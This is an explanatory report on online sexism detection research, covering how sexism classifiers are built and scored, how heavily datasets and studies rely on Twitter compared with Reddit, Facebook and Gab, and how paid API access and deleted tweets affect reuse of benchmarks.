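# Reliance on Twitter in online sexism research, and how classifiers transfer to Reddit, Facebook and Gab

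## What sexism classifiers do and what it means for them to transfer

A sexism classifier is a program that assigns a label such as "sexist" or "not sexist" to a piece of text, usually a single social media post. Moderators use classifiers to decide which posts to look at, because people write far more than any staff could read, and social scientists use them to count sexist posts in collections of millions. To build a classifier, researchers have people label thousands of posts by hand, and a training program then adjusts a statistical model until its output mostly matches those labels. Most of the labeled posts have come from Twitter (now X), though sexism also appears on Reddit, Facebook, Gab and many other sites. Cross-platform transfer is how well a classifier built from one site's posts (the source platform) works on posts from a different site (the target platform).

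### Sexism and misogyny

In *Call me sexist, but* (2020), Samory, Sen and colleagues start from the dictionary definition of sexism as "prejudice, stereotyping, or discrimination, typically against women, on the basis of sex". They found no fuller definition that everyone agrees on, so they built their own scheme from the questionnaires psychologists use to measure sexist attitudes. Those questionnaires cover open contempt, the denial that discrimination still happens, and benevolent sexism, which is the outwardly kind belief that women are pure and need protection.

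In ordinary speech, misogyny means hatred of women. The philosopher Kate Manne rejects that definition in her book *Down Girl* and distinguishes misogyny from sexism by what each does in a male-dominated society. McGlynn explains in *Pornography and the Contrast Between Sexism and Misogyny* that, for Manne, sexism is an ideology that justifies the patriarchal order, for instance through the beliefs that women are natural parents and less rational than men. Misogyny is the hostility that enforces this order when women step out of their expected role, whatever the hostile person feels. McGlynn accepts the distinction but thinks Manne draws it too sharply, because mainstream pornography spreads sexist ideology and is often violent while doing so.

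A classifier given only the text of one post can hardly apply Manne's test. Telling a woman politician to get back to the kitchen both expresses a belief about where women belong and punishes her for leaving. Detection researchers mostly do not attempt the distinction. Abercrombie, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Resources for Automated Identification of Online Gender-Based Violence*, reviewed 63 datasets and found that 28 named sexism as their target, 16 named misogyny, and the two words were often used loosely and interchangeably. Dutta, Banducci and Camargo (2024), in *Divided by discipline?*, found that some researchers treat the words as synonyms, while others treat misogyny as a subset of sexism or an intense form of it. The guidelines for *BiaSWE* (2025), a Swedish dataset, treat misogyny as a subset of sexism and add that it can be unintentional.

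A dataset's label is therefore a poor guide to its contents. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, describe EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism), a competition in which many teams built classifiers for the same 20,000 Reddit and Gab posts. They chose the word "sexism" because they wanted to include subtle and implicit abuse as well as hate. Guest, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny*, chose "misogyny" for their Reddit data, but their category is about as broad as "sexism" in EDOS. Their examples include "I would never let my girlfriend do that", which is controlling but not hateful on its face.

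The definitions of sexism in EXIST and EDOS conflict more sharply. EXIST is a yearly competition on sexism in social networks that began in 2021 with English and Spanish posts. In *Overview of EXIST 2025*, Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2025) count a tweet as sexist if it is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour. One example is a woman's account of waking on the subway to find a stranger's hand on her leg. Kirk and colleagues treat posts that object to sexism as not sexist, and list them among the false alarms of the best EDOS systems. A classifier that reproduced the EXIST labels perfectly would therefore make errors on EDOS, even if both datasets came from the same site.

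### How researchers make a classifier

Researchers first have to collect posts, which is difficult because sexist ones are rare. Kirk and colleagues cite an estimate that abuse of every kind may make up as little as 1% or even 0.1% of what people post. At 1%, a random sample of 20,000 posts would contain about 200 abusive ones, of which only some would be sexist. Researchers therefore look for posts where they expect to find sexism. The EXIST organisers searched Twitter for more than 400 expressions, many of them common in remarks that belittle women, and downloaded over eight million tweets before choosing about 10,000. Guest and colleagues took whole conversations from 34 Reddit forums that were misogynistic or related to misogyny, and added 71 forums at random for contrast. For EDOS, Kirk and colleagues combined six methods, including keyword lists and the scores of existing toxicity classifiers,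 and ended with a collection in which 24% of posts are sexist. The share of sexist posts in each of these datasets depends on how the researchers searched, so it is not an estimate of how common sexism is on the site.

Next the researchers write guidelines and have people apply them. Nineteen trained annotators, all identifying as women, labelled EDOS. Three of them judged each post, and experts decided whenever the three disagreed about whether it was sexist. Guest and colleagues had their annotators discuss disagreements in weekly meetings. Before those meetings, agreement on the yes-or-no question was 0.48 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is low for language research but typical for labelling abuse. Recently, researchers have used language models for part of the labelling. Gajewska (2026), in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection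 in Polish Social Media*, had GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3 label Facebook comments separately, with an expert deciding where they differed. On a sample of 100 comments, the two models matched an expert's own labels 79% and 73% of the time.

The third step is training. Most teams start from a model such as BERT, which Google had already trained on a large body of general text, and fine-tune it on the labelled posts. The model produces a probability that a post is sexist, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights slightly to bring that probability closer to the human label. This process repeats over the whole training set. The model can learn to rely on any feature that occurs with the label often enough in that particular collection, whether or not the feature makes a post sexist.

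Finally, the researchers test the model on posts they kept out of training. Kirk and colleagues used 70% of EDOS for training, 10% for comparing versions and choosing settings (development), and 20% for the final test. The EXIST organisers split their tweets more strictly. Their training set ends in February 2022, their test set starts that August, and no author appears twice, so recognising one person's style doesn't improve a model's score.

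### How to read the scores

Guest and colleagues tested one of their models, a version of BERT with extra weight on the rare class, on 1,277 Reddit entries and published the full count of its right and wrong answers.

| | Model: misogynistic | Model: not misogynistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: misogynistic | 52 | 51 | 103 |
| Annotators: not misogynistic | 86 | 1,088 | 1,174 |
| Total | 138 | 1,139 | 1,277 |

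Researchers call such a table a confusion matrix, and all the common scores come out of it:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (52 + 1,088) / 1,277 = 0.89.
- Precision is the share of flagged entries that really are misogynistic: 52 / 138 = 0.38.
- Recall is the share of misogynistic entries that the model flagged: 52 / 103 = 0.50.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), here 0.43. It stays near the lower of the two, so flagging everything does not earn a good score.
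- Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. The "not misogynistic" class has an F1 of 0.94, so macro F1 is (0.43 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.69.

Accuracy is the least useful of these metrics here. A program that always answered "not misogynistic" would have an accuracy of 0.92, higher than the real model's, without finding any misogyny. Its macro F1 would be 0.48. On EDOS, always answering "not sexist" gives a macro F1 of 0.43, and the winning team reached 0.87, so real systems compete roughly within that range.

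Two published F1 scores may not measure the same thing. The EDOS organisers ranked systems by macro F1. For the yes-or-no task, the EXIST organisers report F1 for the sexist class alone, beside an official measure of their own. *Why EXIST?* keeps that practice for the latest edition, EXIST 2026, which covers memes and TikTok videos and no longer tweets. Guest and colleagues' model would score 0.69 by macro F1 and 0.43 by F1 for the sexist class. Macro F1 also has two formulas. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that they can differ by as much as 0.5, although the gap is under 0.01 for the matrix above. The accuracy of 0.93 and F1 of 0.43 that Guest and colleagues quote side by side in their abstract belong to two different models.

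Scores also depend on the base rate, the share of posts in a collection that are sexist. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that accuracy, precision and macro F1 change with how common each class is, while recall within a class does not. If the model above had the same error rates on a site where 1% of posts are misogynistic, it would correctly flag about 50 of every 10,000 posts and wrongly flag about 725. Its precision would fall from 0.38 to 0.07 and its macro F1 from 0.69 to 0.54.

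### The four sites

Twitter, now X, is a social network for short posts, which anyone with an account can generally read unless the author has restricted them. The company's staff and software do most of the moderating.

Reddit is a collection of topic-based forums called subreddits, most of which anyone can read. Volunteers run each subreddit and remove posts that break its rules, while the company enforces a shorter set of rules across the site.

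Facebook connects people mainly with friends, family and groups, and many posts are visible only to them, though anyone can read comments on public pages. The company moderates with staff, contractors and software, and people who run a page or group can also delete comments.

Gab is a social network with a format like Twitter's that opened in 2016 as a rival to the mainstream sites. Its posts are mostly public. Kirk and colleagues describe it as explicitly protective of free speech, including far-right speech. Its operators remove much less content than Twitter, Reddit and Facebook do.

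These arrangements affect what a researcher can collect, since private posts are inaccessible and deleted ones are usually gone. The sites also differ in language and norms.

### Three tests that people confuse

A held-out test measures how well a classifier does on new posts from the collection it was trained on. The training and test posts share search terms, annotators and guidelines, and usually come from the same months. If the collectors searched for a particular insult and most posts containing it were sexist, a model can score well by spotting the insult. The test won't reveal this, because the insult is common in the test set too. Samory and colleagues concluded that the sexism classifiers of their day relied on a very narrow set of verbal markers and generalised poorly beyond their training data. For hate speech in general, *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style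 Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports the same pattern from earlier studies, in which models that rely on certain slurs or group names can miss hatred worded differently on another site.

A dataset that mixes sites does not test transfer if systems are trained and tested on the same mix. EDOS draws equally on Reddit and Gab, but systems trained on both, and the published scores pool the two. A macro F1 of 0.87 on EDOS is therefore not evidence that a classifier transfers from Reddit to Gab, or from either to another site.

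A second kind of test uses another dataset from the same site, such as a set of tweets collected by a different team. The site stays the same, but the definition of sexism, the sampling and the annotators change, often all together. This is one form of cross-dataset test, which *xList-Hate* (2026) describes for hate speech as training on one dataset and evaluating on others with no further adaptation. Scores can drop sharply in such a test for reasons unrelated to the platform. For example, the difference between the EXIST and EDOS rules on posts that criticise sexism would be enough to cause a drop.

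Only a test on another site gives direct evidence about cross-platform transfer, and even then the site is rarely the only thing that changes. Published "cross-dataset" results often don't separate transfer between sites from transfer within one site. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026), a study of general hate speech, trains classifiers on one dataset and tests them on another. One of its datasets contains tweets and another mixes tweets with Gab posts, so a test from the first to the second crosses to a new site for only some of the posts. The datasets also differ in sampling, target groups and annotation. To compare them, the researchers had to reduce every label to "hate" or "not hate", which counts tweets that annotators had called merely offensive as "not hate".

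A clean experiment would change only the site and keep the definition, sampling method, annotators and period constant. Gajewska's Polish study was far from that. She trained BERT on posts from Wykop, a Polish social site, labelled for harmful content of all kinds. It scored a macro F1 of 0.875 on held-out Wykop posts and 0.568 on Facebook comments labelled for misogyny, a drop of 0.31. The same kind of model reached only 0.753 when she trained it on the Facebook comments themselves, so about 0.12 of the drop remains even with training data from the target, perhaps because the task is harder or the examples are few. The other 0.19 is a better measure of the loss from training on Wykop, but it still combines the change of site with a change from general harm to misogyny and a change of subject, because every Facebook comment came from discussions of one controversy about one celebrity.

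## How much of the research rests on Twitter

About two thirds of published work on automated sexism detection uses data from Twitter. The share is 62% of the studies in one review and 68% of the datasets in another, although counting those datasets differently lowers the second figure to about half. Facebook, Reddit and Gab each appear in fewer than one in ten of those studies or datasets.

These numbers come from systematic reviews, in which researchers set search terms and inclusion rules beforehand and then record the same facts about every qualifying paper. The rules differ between reviews, which accounts for some of the differences in their results.

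### Counting studies

Dutta and colleagues reviewed papers from 2012 to 2022 that classify or measure sexism or misogyny in online text. They began with about 1,700 records, mostly from the research database Web of Science. A topic model, which is a program that groups texts by their wording, sorted the abstracts into themes. The team kept the theme on hate speech detection in social media, added some papers by following citations, and read the remaining candidates in full. That left 45 studies. (Their account of the search gives 48, but the results use 45.)

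Of the 45 studies, 28 used Twitter. Three used the Everyday Sexism Project, a website where people report sexism they have experienced. Facebook, Reddit and Gab had two studies each. The figures don't add up to 45 because a study can count under several platforms and the published table omits most platforms that only one study used.

The 28 Twitter studies draw on overlapping sets of tweets. More than half of all 45 studies relied on labels from an existing dataset. Fourteen used one or both of two Twitter datasets that Zeerak Talat published in 2016, one of them with Dirk Hovy, and 13 used tweets from a series of competitions called Automatic Misogyny Identification. Anything unusual in the search terms or labels of one of these datasets affects every study that reuses it.

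The review's selection rules may also raise Twitter's share. Dutta and colleagues generally excluded papers whose main purpose was to present a dataset or describe a competition, which could leave out papers that introduced posts from a new site. The period they reviewed also ends before EDOS, the large 2023 competition that used Reddit and Gab posts.

A later review, *A Systematic Literature Review on Automatic Sexism Detection in Social Media* (Lei, Abdullah and Aris, 2024), covers 48 studies published up to September 2024. It records the name, language and size of 45 datasets but gives no count by platform. Of the 47 studies cited in its summary table, 19 have Twitter, tweets or X in the title, and none has Reddit, Facebook or Gab. The true number for Twitter must be higher, because many other titles mention only "social media" or no source.

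### Counting datasets

Abercrombie and colleagues counted datasets rather than studies, so a dataset that fourteen studies reuse counts once. In April 2023 they searched a computer science bibliography and an online catalogue of hate speech data. They included any hand-labelled dataset whose labels covered sexism, misogyny or other gender-based abuse. In 19 of the 63 datasets they found, gender-based abuse is only one category in a wider hate speech scheme.

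They report that 51.8% of the datasets come from Twitter, "exclusively or in combination with other sources". The corresponding figures are 8.2% for YouTube, 7.1% each for Reddit, Gab and news websites, and 5.9% for Facebook.

These can't be shares of 63 datasets. 51.8% of 63 is 32.6, and 7.1% of 63 is 4.5, neither of which is close to a whole number. The review also has a table listing the sources of every dataset, so anyone can repeat the count. The following figures are a recount from that table, not published results:

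- 32 datasets contain only Twitter data.
- 11 combine Twitter with at least one other source.
- 20 contain no Twitter data.

Twitter is therefore a source for 43 of the 63 datasets, or 68%.

The published percentages make sense as shares of platform mentions. In the table, 47 datasets have one source and 16 have between two and five. Counting each source separately gives 86 mentions: 43 for Twitter, seven for YouTube, and six each for Facebook, Reddit, Gab and news sites. The published figures fit a total of 85 almost exactly, since 44/85 is 51.8%, 7/85 is 8.2%, 6/85 is 7.1% and 5/85 is 5.9%. Abercrombie and colleagues probably counted mentions, with totals that differed from the recount by one for some platforms, and reported the results as shares of datasets.

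The mistake makes the field look more varied than it is. A reader who trusted the 51.8% figure would conclude that nearly half of the datasets contain no tweets, when the real share is under a third. The review's figure for datasets with mixed sources also exaggerates this variety. It is given as 34.9%, which would be 22 of 63, but the table shows 16, or 25%.

### How the unit changes the answer

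The same table can give several answers, all of them correct for what they count.

| What is counted | Total | Twitter's part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with any Twitter data | 63 | 43 | 68% |
| Datasets with only Twitter data | 63 | 32 | 51% |
| Mentions of a platform | 86 | 43 | 50% |
| Posts in datasets with any Twitter data | 2.66 million | 1.65 million | 62% |
| Posts in datasets with only Twitter data | 2.66 million | 1.19 million | 45% |

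Mentions are the least informative unit because Twitter's share of them falls whenever a team adds data from a second site, even if the number of tweets stays the same. For example, one set of memes in the table comes from five sites, so it adds one mention for Twitter and four for other sites.

Counting posts seems more concrete, since a classifier learns from posts. Between 45% and 62% of all the posts come from Twitter. The two rows for posts give a range because the table doesn't say how many posts in a mixed dataset are tweets. This estimate depends heavily on a few datasets, as three of them hold 46% of the posts. Removing the largest, a collection of 497,660 tweets in six languages, would lower the share of posts in Twitter-only datasets from 45% to 32%, while removing the second largest instead, 450,000 comments from online comment forums, would raise it to 54%. Some of the listed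 sizes also look wrong. For example, the table gives 91 posts for the dataset of Samory and colleagues, which is far too few for the experiments they ran. It gives no size for one other dataset.

The count of datasets is the most useful of these for a researcher looking for training data. The count of studies better indicates what the published findings are based on. The two counts give fairly similar shares, 68% and 62%.

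There is little data for studying Reddit, Facebook or Gab separately. Of the 63 datasets, only one, by Guest and colleagues, consists entirely of Reddit posts, and only one consists entirely of Gab posts. None consists entirely of Facebook posts. EDOS combines Reddit and Gab, and three of the six datasets with Gab posts are successive editions of EXIST, which the table lists as mixtures of Gab and Twitter. Researchers who want to train a classifier on one site and test it on another can choose from 32 datasets if they train on Twitter. To train on one of the other three sites, they must mostly extract its posts from mixed datasets, which is possible only if the released data record where each post came from.

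### Is sexism research unusual?

Research on online abuse in general relies on Twitter to a similar degree. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) examined 63 datasets for hate speech, harassment, bullying and related behaviour. Twitter was a source for 39 of them (62%), of which 36 used Twitter alone and three also used Facebook. Facebook was a source for six datasets, and Reddit and YouTube for one each.

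They included only data that other researchers could obtain. When a paper released data in several languages or from several platforms, they usually counted each part as a separate dataset, which partly explains why they found so few mixed datasets. They also gave every dataset equal weight whatever its size, reasoning that small datasets are often more carefully labelled than large ones.

In a broader review, *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024) found 341 papers, published up to March 2022, that introduced 492 datasets of hateful communication. Twitter was a source for 272 datasets (55%), followed by YouTube with 54, Facebook with 50, Reddit with 40, Wikipedia with 33 and Instagram with 16. Sexism was the main topic of only 13 datasets, although 172 included gender among the targets of hate.

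| Review | What it covers | Twitter | Facebook | Reddit | Gab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | 45 studies of sexism or misogyny | 28 (62%) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Abercrombie and colleagues, recounted | 63 datasets with labels for gender-based abuse | 43 (68%) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Vidgen and Derczynski | 63 datasets of abuse | 39 (62%) | 6 | 1 | not given |
| Yu and colleagues | 492 datasets of hateful communication | 272 (55%) | 50 | 40 | not given |

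Yu and colleagues' figure may be lower because they included cyberbullying and toxicity, which researchers have often studied on Wikipedia, Instagram and YouTube. It's hard to tell whether sexism research depends on Twitter more than research on related topics does, since the reviews define a dataset differently. Abercrombie and colleagues also searched the catalogue that Vidgen and Derczynski set up, so many of the same datasets contribute to both counts, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent counts would be.

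### Twitter and English

English dominates this research as much as Twitter does. Dutta and colleagues found English data in 36 of their 45 studies, and Yu and colleagues found it in 61% of their datasets. Of the 45 datasets Lei and colleagues listed, 22 are in English, ten are in Spanish, and no other language has more than three.

The recount of Abercrombie and colleagues' table suggests that the skew towards Twitter is separate from the skew towards English. Twitter is a source for 16 of the 26 datasets that are only in English (62%), 18 of the 28 that contain no English (64%), and all nine that combine English with another language. Collecting more data in other languages would not, by itself, have made the field less dependent on Twitter.

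Language does affect which sources researchers use instead of Twitter. Ten datasets in the table contain neither English nor Twitter data, and six draw on the comment sections of German, Austrian, Korean or Brazilian news sites. Others use Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, or PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board.

Reddit and Gab data, by contrast, are almost all in English. Five of the six datasets with Reddit posts are only in English, and the sixth is in Danish. All six with Gab posts include English, three of them alongside Spanish. Three of the six Facebook datasets are in Italian, Bangla and Danish, two mix English with South Asian languages, and the only one purely in English combines Facebook material with conversations between people and chatbots. Someone who has trained a classifier on English tweets can therefore find labelled Reddit or Gab posts to test it on, but hardly any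 Facebook posts. For Danish or Bangla, Facebook data are easier to find than Gab data. Results are hard to compare across the three sites because a change of site often means a change of language too.

### Has the reliance eased?

New datasets became less dependent on Twitter after 2020. Sorting the 63 datasets in Abercrombie and colleagues' table by year of publication gives this recount:

| Published | Datasets | With any Twitter data | With only Twitter data |
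|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | 30 | 26 (87%) | 21 (70%) |
| 2021 to April 2023 | 33 | 17 (52%) | 11 (33%) |

The change came from faster growth in datasets without Twitter data, which rose from four in the first five years to 16 in the period that followed. Datasets with some Twitter data also increased. The table has 15 from 2021 and 2022, or about seven a year, up from about five a year before that. Yu and colleagues saw a related trend in hate research generally, with researchers increasingly using two or more platforms from about 2018. These trends began before Twitter started charging for basic access to its data in 2023, so the charge can't have caused them.

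None of these reviews has a count by platform for the years since April 2023. Individual datasets from those years are examples of what has appeared, but they can't show what percentage of the research uses Twitter.

Several datasets use video. *MuSeD* (De Grazia, Pastells and colleagues, 2025) collected 400 Spanish videos, 367 from TikTok and 33 from BitChute, a video site with little moderation. *Beyond Binary Classification* (De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2026) added 428 short videos from YouTube. The 2025 edition of EXIST combined tweets with memes and TikTok videos, and the 2026 edition dropped the tweets.

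Research on images and video has relied less on Twitter than research on text. The 2026 paper on Spanish videos compares ten image and video datasets on sexism or misogyny, including its own. Twitter is a source for two of them, Reddit for three and Facebook for four.

Much of the recent variety in platforms therefore comes with a change of medium, which makes it less useful for text classifiers than it appears. A text classifier can process a video's transcript and any words on the screen, but the sexism may be in the pictures or the tone of voice. The annotators of MuSeD, working in two teams, labelled the text first and the full video later. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was about 0.72 for the text and 0.83 to 0.85 for the video. If people find the text harder to judge without the video, a classifier trained on tweets may fail on TikTok transcripts simply because the evidence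 is missing.

Other recent datasets contain text from outside Twitter, but all are far smaller than EDOS, which has 20,000 posts. *BiaSWE* has 450 posts from Flashback, a large Swedish discussion forum. Dev, Sultana and Bosu (2025), in *Beyond Binary Moderation*, assembled 1,440 comments from the code-sharing site GitHub, most of them from an earlier GitHub dataset. They used the comments to test instructions for large language models, not to train a classifier. Gajewska's Polish Facebook comments, from 2026, all concern a single controversy.

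Researchers also continue to build new datasets from Twitter. In *MISO-BR*, Passos, Miranda and Cavalcanti (2026) published a Brazilian Portuguese dataset of 896 texts. They could not afford official access to X, so they wrote a program to copy 614 comments from the site, then used a language model to discard 259 of them as neutral. They took another 542 texts from OLID-BR, an earlier collection of Twitter and YouTube comments. Of the eight Brazilian datasets they list as relevant to misogyny, six contain Twitter data, and the other two come from Instagram and a news site.

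Published studies will probably change more slowly than datasets, because researchers keep using old datasets for years. In Lei and colleagues' table, nine studies used the English tweets from a 2018 misogyny competition, and only one used EDOS, which had been available for more than a year when they finished their search. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because their selection left out the many teams that built systems for the EDOS competition itself. Still, a dataset from 2018 has had five more years to become a standard benchmark, and a new system's scores are more useful to other researchers if they already know the data.

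## Why researchers chose Twitter, and what changed when access closed

Twitter became the main source of data for sexism detection largely because it was the easiest big site to collect from. Until 2023, a program could search its public posts for free, and the company's rules on sharing the results were fairly lenient. The first labelled datasets also led later studies to reuse the same tweets. In 2023 and 2024, Twitter, Reddit and Facebook each closed or restricted the tools researchers had relied on, making it harder to collect both new tweets and posts from the obvious alternatives.

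### Free search and public posts

An API (application programming interface) lets one program request data from another. With Twitter's API, a researcher could search by word, hashtag or account name within a range of dates and receive the matching posts with their times and authors. Abercrombie and colleagues describe Twitter as by far the most accessible platform with an API, with more lenient policies on collecting and sharing data. Vidgen and Derczynski give the same explanation for Twitter's use in abuse research generally. They add that social scientists who work with online data had already complained that the field overused Twitter for this reason.

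*Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (Strathern and Pfeffer, 2022) shows how much data a small team could collect from Twitter. It studies abuse of the actress Amber Heard after she accused her then husband, Johnny Depp, of domestic violence. In January 2022, Strathern and Pfeffer used Twitter's API for academics to download 266,579 tweets from the previous three years that mentioned her account.

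Keyword search also reduced the cost of labelling, which usually exceeds the cost of downloading. If 1% of posts on a site were sexist, a team would have to label about 100,000 random posts to find 1,000 sexist ones, or 300,000 judgements with three annotators per post. In a collection where 24% of posts are sexist, as in EDOS, the team would need only about 4,200 posts and 12,500 judgements.

Researchers relied heavily on such targeting. In the datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, an average of 36.7% of the content was abusive. The figure was about 1% in two datasets of video game forum posts whose makers did not target abuse. Among the sexism datasets that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed, nearly all of those with a stated sampling method used keyword search. Most of the others came from places known for hateful posts, and only one team, working on Korean news comments, relied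 on random selection.

Open access can't fully explain why researchers chose Twitter. Reddit also had a free API before 2023, and an independent archive made its old posts easy to search, yet far fewer sexism datasets draw on it. One likely reason is that tweets are short and often make sense alone, while many Reddit comments are hard to judge without the conversation above them. Another is that researchers already had labelled tweets.

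### How a dataset becomes a benchmark

Researchers test their methods on shared datasets, called benchmarks, so that they can compare scores. The most popular in sexism detection are Talat's two Twitter datasets from 2016 and the tweets from the Automatic Misogyny Identification competitions, each of which appears in about 30% of the studies that Dutta and colleagues reviewed. The larger of Talat's datasets, published with Hovy, has about 16,000 tweets, and older papers cite it as "Waseem and Hovy". Five of the studies used HatEval, a 2019 competition on hatred of women and immigrants, and four used the first edition of EXIST. All of these contain tweets, and the only common benchmark in the review that doesn't comes from the Everyday Sexism Project.

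This reuse tends to sustain itself. A researcher who wants to show that a new method beats earlier ones needs their scores on the same test posts, and those scores exist only for datasets that earlier papers used. If she labels Facebook comments instead, she must pay annotators and rerun the older methods on those comments before she can compare anything, so using the tweets is much cheaper. Her paper then adds another score for that dataset, which gives the next researcher a slightly better reason to choose it.

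Vidgen and Derczynski's review of abuse research fits this account. They found that three datasets dominated the field, especially in papers proposing new engineering methods, where comparison with earlier scores matters most. Two of the datasets contain tweets, and the third contains Wikipedia comments.

Competitions strengthen the effect because they produce many comparable scores. In a 2019 competition on offensive tweets, 800 teams downloaded the training data and 115 submitted systems. Organisers also reuse their methods from one competition to the next. For example, Elisabetta Fersini and Paolo Rosso helped to build an early dataset of misogynistic tweets in 2018 and were among the organisers of HatEval a year later. People who already have search terms and guidelines that work on Twitter have little reason to develop new ones for another site.

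However, studies that reuse a dataset inherit its flaws. Vidgen and Derczynski cite a finding by Wiegand and colleagues that two people wrote 70% of the sexist tweets in Talat and Hovy's dataset. A model can therefore score well partly by learning how those two people write, so a higher score on these tweets may not mean that it detects sexism better.

### The case for Twitter and the case against

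Twitter is convenient to study, but researchers who want to measure sexist attacks on public figures also need data from it, because politicians, journalists and actors have public accounts there that any stranger can address. Strathern and Pfeffer cite studies of Twitter abuse aimed at politicians in Canada, the United States, Spain and Japan. In the Spanish study, Beltran and colleagues found that remarks about appearance and infantilising words were disproportionately common in tweets addressed to women politicians.

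Searching by account name can also find abuse that a keyword search for insults would miss. Strathern and Pfeffer collected tweets that named Heard's account, whatever else they contained, so their data include sarcasm and insinuation. They labelled the 5,000 most retweeted posts using 11 categories, seven of them for implicit misogyny. Perspective, a widely used Google tool for detecting toxic language, missed much of the misogyny in these posts, especially in those without swear words.

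The other argument for Twitter is that shared data let researchers measure progress. If ten teams each test a different method on a different collection, nobody can tell whether the highest score came from the best method or the easiest posts. Testing every method on the same tweets solves that problem, even if the tweets are imperfect.

Abercrombie and colleagues found no sign that the needs of people who suffer online abuse, or of the organisations that support them, had influenced the choice of platform. They suggest building a site where victims and witnesses could submit examples, so that the data would reflect the abuse people encounter. Tweets also leave out abuse in private groups and messages. Research cited by Vidgen and Derczynski found that Twitter users were younger and wealthier than the general population.

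Shared data can also lead researchers to focus too narrowly on the benchmark. Dutta and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that most research concentrates on building models, with little attention to whether they work in other contexts.

The case for using Twitter data is strongest when Twitter itself is the subject. Abuse of women politicians on Twitter, for example, is worth measuring whether or not the results apply elsewhere. The case for training a general sexism classifier on tweets alone is much weaker. Researchers need a common dataset to compare classifiers, but it could come from any site or from several. The EDOS competition showed this by attracting many teams to work on Reddit and Gab posts.

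### The end of free access to Twitter

Twitter ended free access to its API in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. Mehta (2025) reports in *X is testing a pay-per-use pricing model for its API* that the company then introduced monthly plans at $100, $5,000 and $42,000. The free service for academics ended the same year, as Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. The cheapest paid plan later rose to $200 a month. In *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, Duong (2026) describes the data limits on the $200 and $5,000 plans as restrictive.

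In February 2026 X moved to charging by use. According to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026), only apps that serve as public utilities kept free access. X's price table from July 2026 lists $0.005 for each post and $0.01 for each user profile. By late November X also limited customers on this plan to 3 million posts a month, and anyone who needs more must buy an Enterprise plan.

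At $0.005 a post, some well-known collections would cost roughly the following to download again, assuming that every post still existed:

| Collection | Posts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Talat and Hovy's labelled tweets | 16,000 | $80 |
| Strathern and Pfeffer's tweets about Amber Heard | 266,579 | $1,333 |
| The tweets EXIST's organisers searched through | over 8 million | over $40,000 |

The current price is manageable for a small study but a serious obstacle to building a benchmark the way researchers built the larger ones. The EXIST organisers kept about one in 800 of the tweets they downloaded. At today's price they would pay about $4 per tweet kept, before labelling, and the download would take three billing periods because of the monthly limit. A team on a tight budget now has good reason to search more narrowly, for instance with a short list of insults, although that makes the sample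 less varied.

### Why datasets of tweet IDs decay

For most of the Twitter datasets in Abercrombie and colleagues' review, researchers released only each tweet's ID number and label because of licensing and privacy concerns. Anyone who wants the text must send the IDs to the API, which returns the posts that are still public, a process called rehydration. Releasing only IDs protects people who delete a post, since the text isn't kept in a public research file, but the dataset shrinks whenever an author deletes a tweet or makes an account private, or the company suspends an account.

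The losses can be large. Vidgen and Derczynski cite an estimate by Chung and colleagues that a dataset of counterspeech (replies that argue against hate) lost more than 60% of its content within 12 months. This estimate covers one dataset on a related subject, so the rate may not apply to sexism datasets. Vidgen and Derczynski also report considerable losses from Talat and Hovy's tweets but give no percentage.

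The missing posts are a biased sample because moderators remove abusive posts more often than harmless ones, and blatant abuse more often than subtle abuse. Consider a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 tweets, 3,000 of them sexist. If 60% of the sexist tweets and 30% of the others disappear, 1,200 sexist tweets and 4,900 others remain. The dataset has shrunk by 39%, and the share of sexist tweets has fallen from 30% to about 20%. The remaining sexist tweets are also likely to be milder than the original ones, and so harder for a classifier to recognise.

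The loss of posts therefore weakens the main argument for using an old benchmark, that everyone tests on the same posts. Two teams that rehydrate the dataset three years apart get different test sets under the same name. The later team may report a lower score for an equally good method, because its test set has fewer sexist posts and those that remain are subtler. Both teams could avoid this by running their methods on one saved copy, but the rules that led researchers to release only IDs also make such copies hard to share.

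Deletion is a bigger problem than price for researchers who want to reuse Talat and Hovy's dataset. X charges only for posts that the API returns, so rehydrating the remaining tweets would cost at most $80, but researchers can't recover deleted tweets by paying.

### Reddit, Facebook and Gab

Access to the other sites did not improve when Twitter restricted its own. Before 2023, many researchers studying Reddit used Pushshift, an independent project that copied nearly all public posts and comments into a searchable archive. Reddit cut off Pushshift's access in May 2023 and later let it reopen only for approved moderators. In July 2023, Reddit also limited free use of its API to 100 requests a minute and began charging heavy commercial users $0.24 per 1,000 requests.

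For most academic projects, losing the archive mattered more than the new limit. A single request can return up to 100 posts, so a patient researcher can still collect a lot. But Reddit's API generally shows only about the latest 1,000 items in any list, so it is poor for finding rare posts from past years. Copies of Pushshift's older files still circulate, and they include posts that people have since deleted, which makes them more useful but harder to use ethically.

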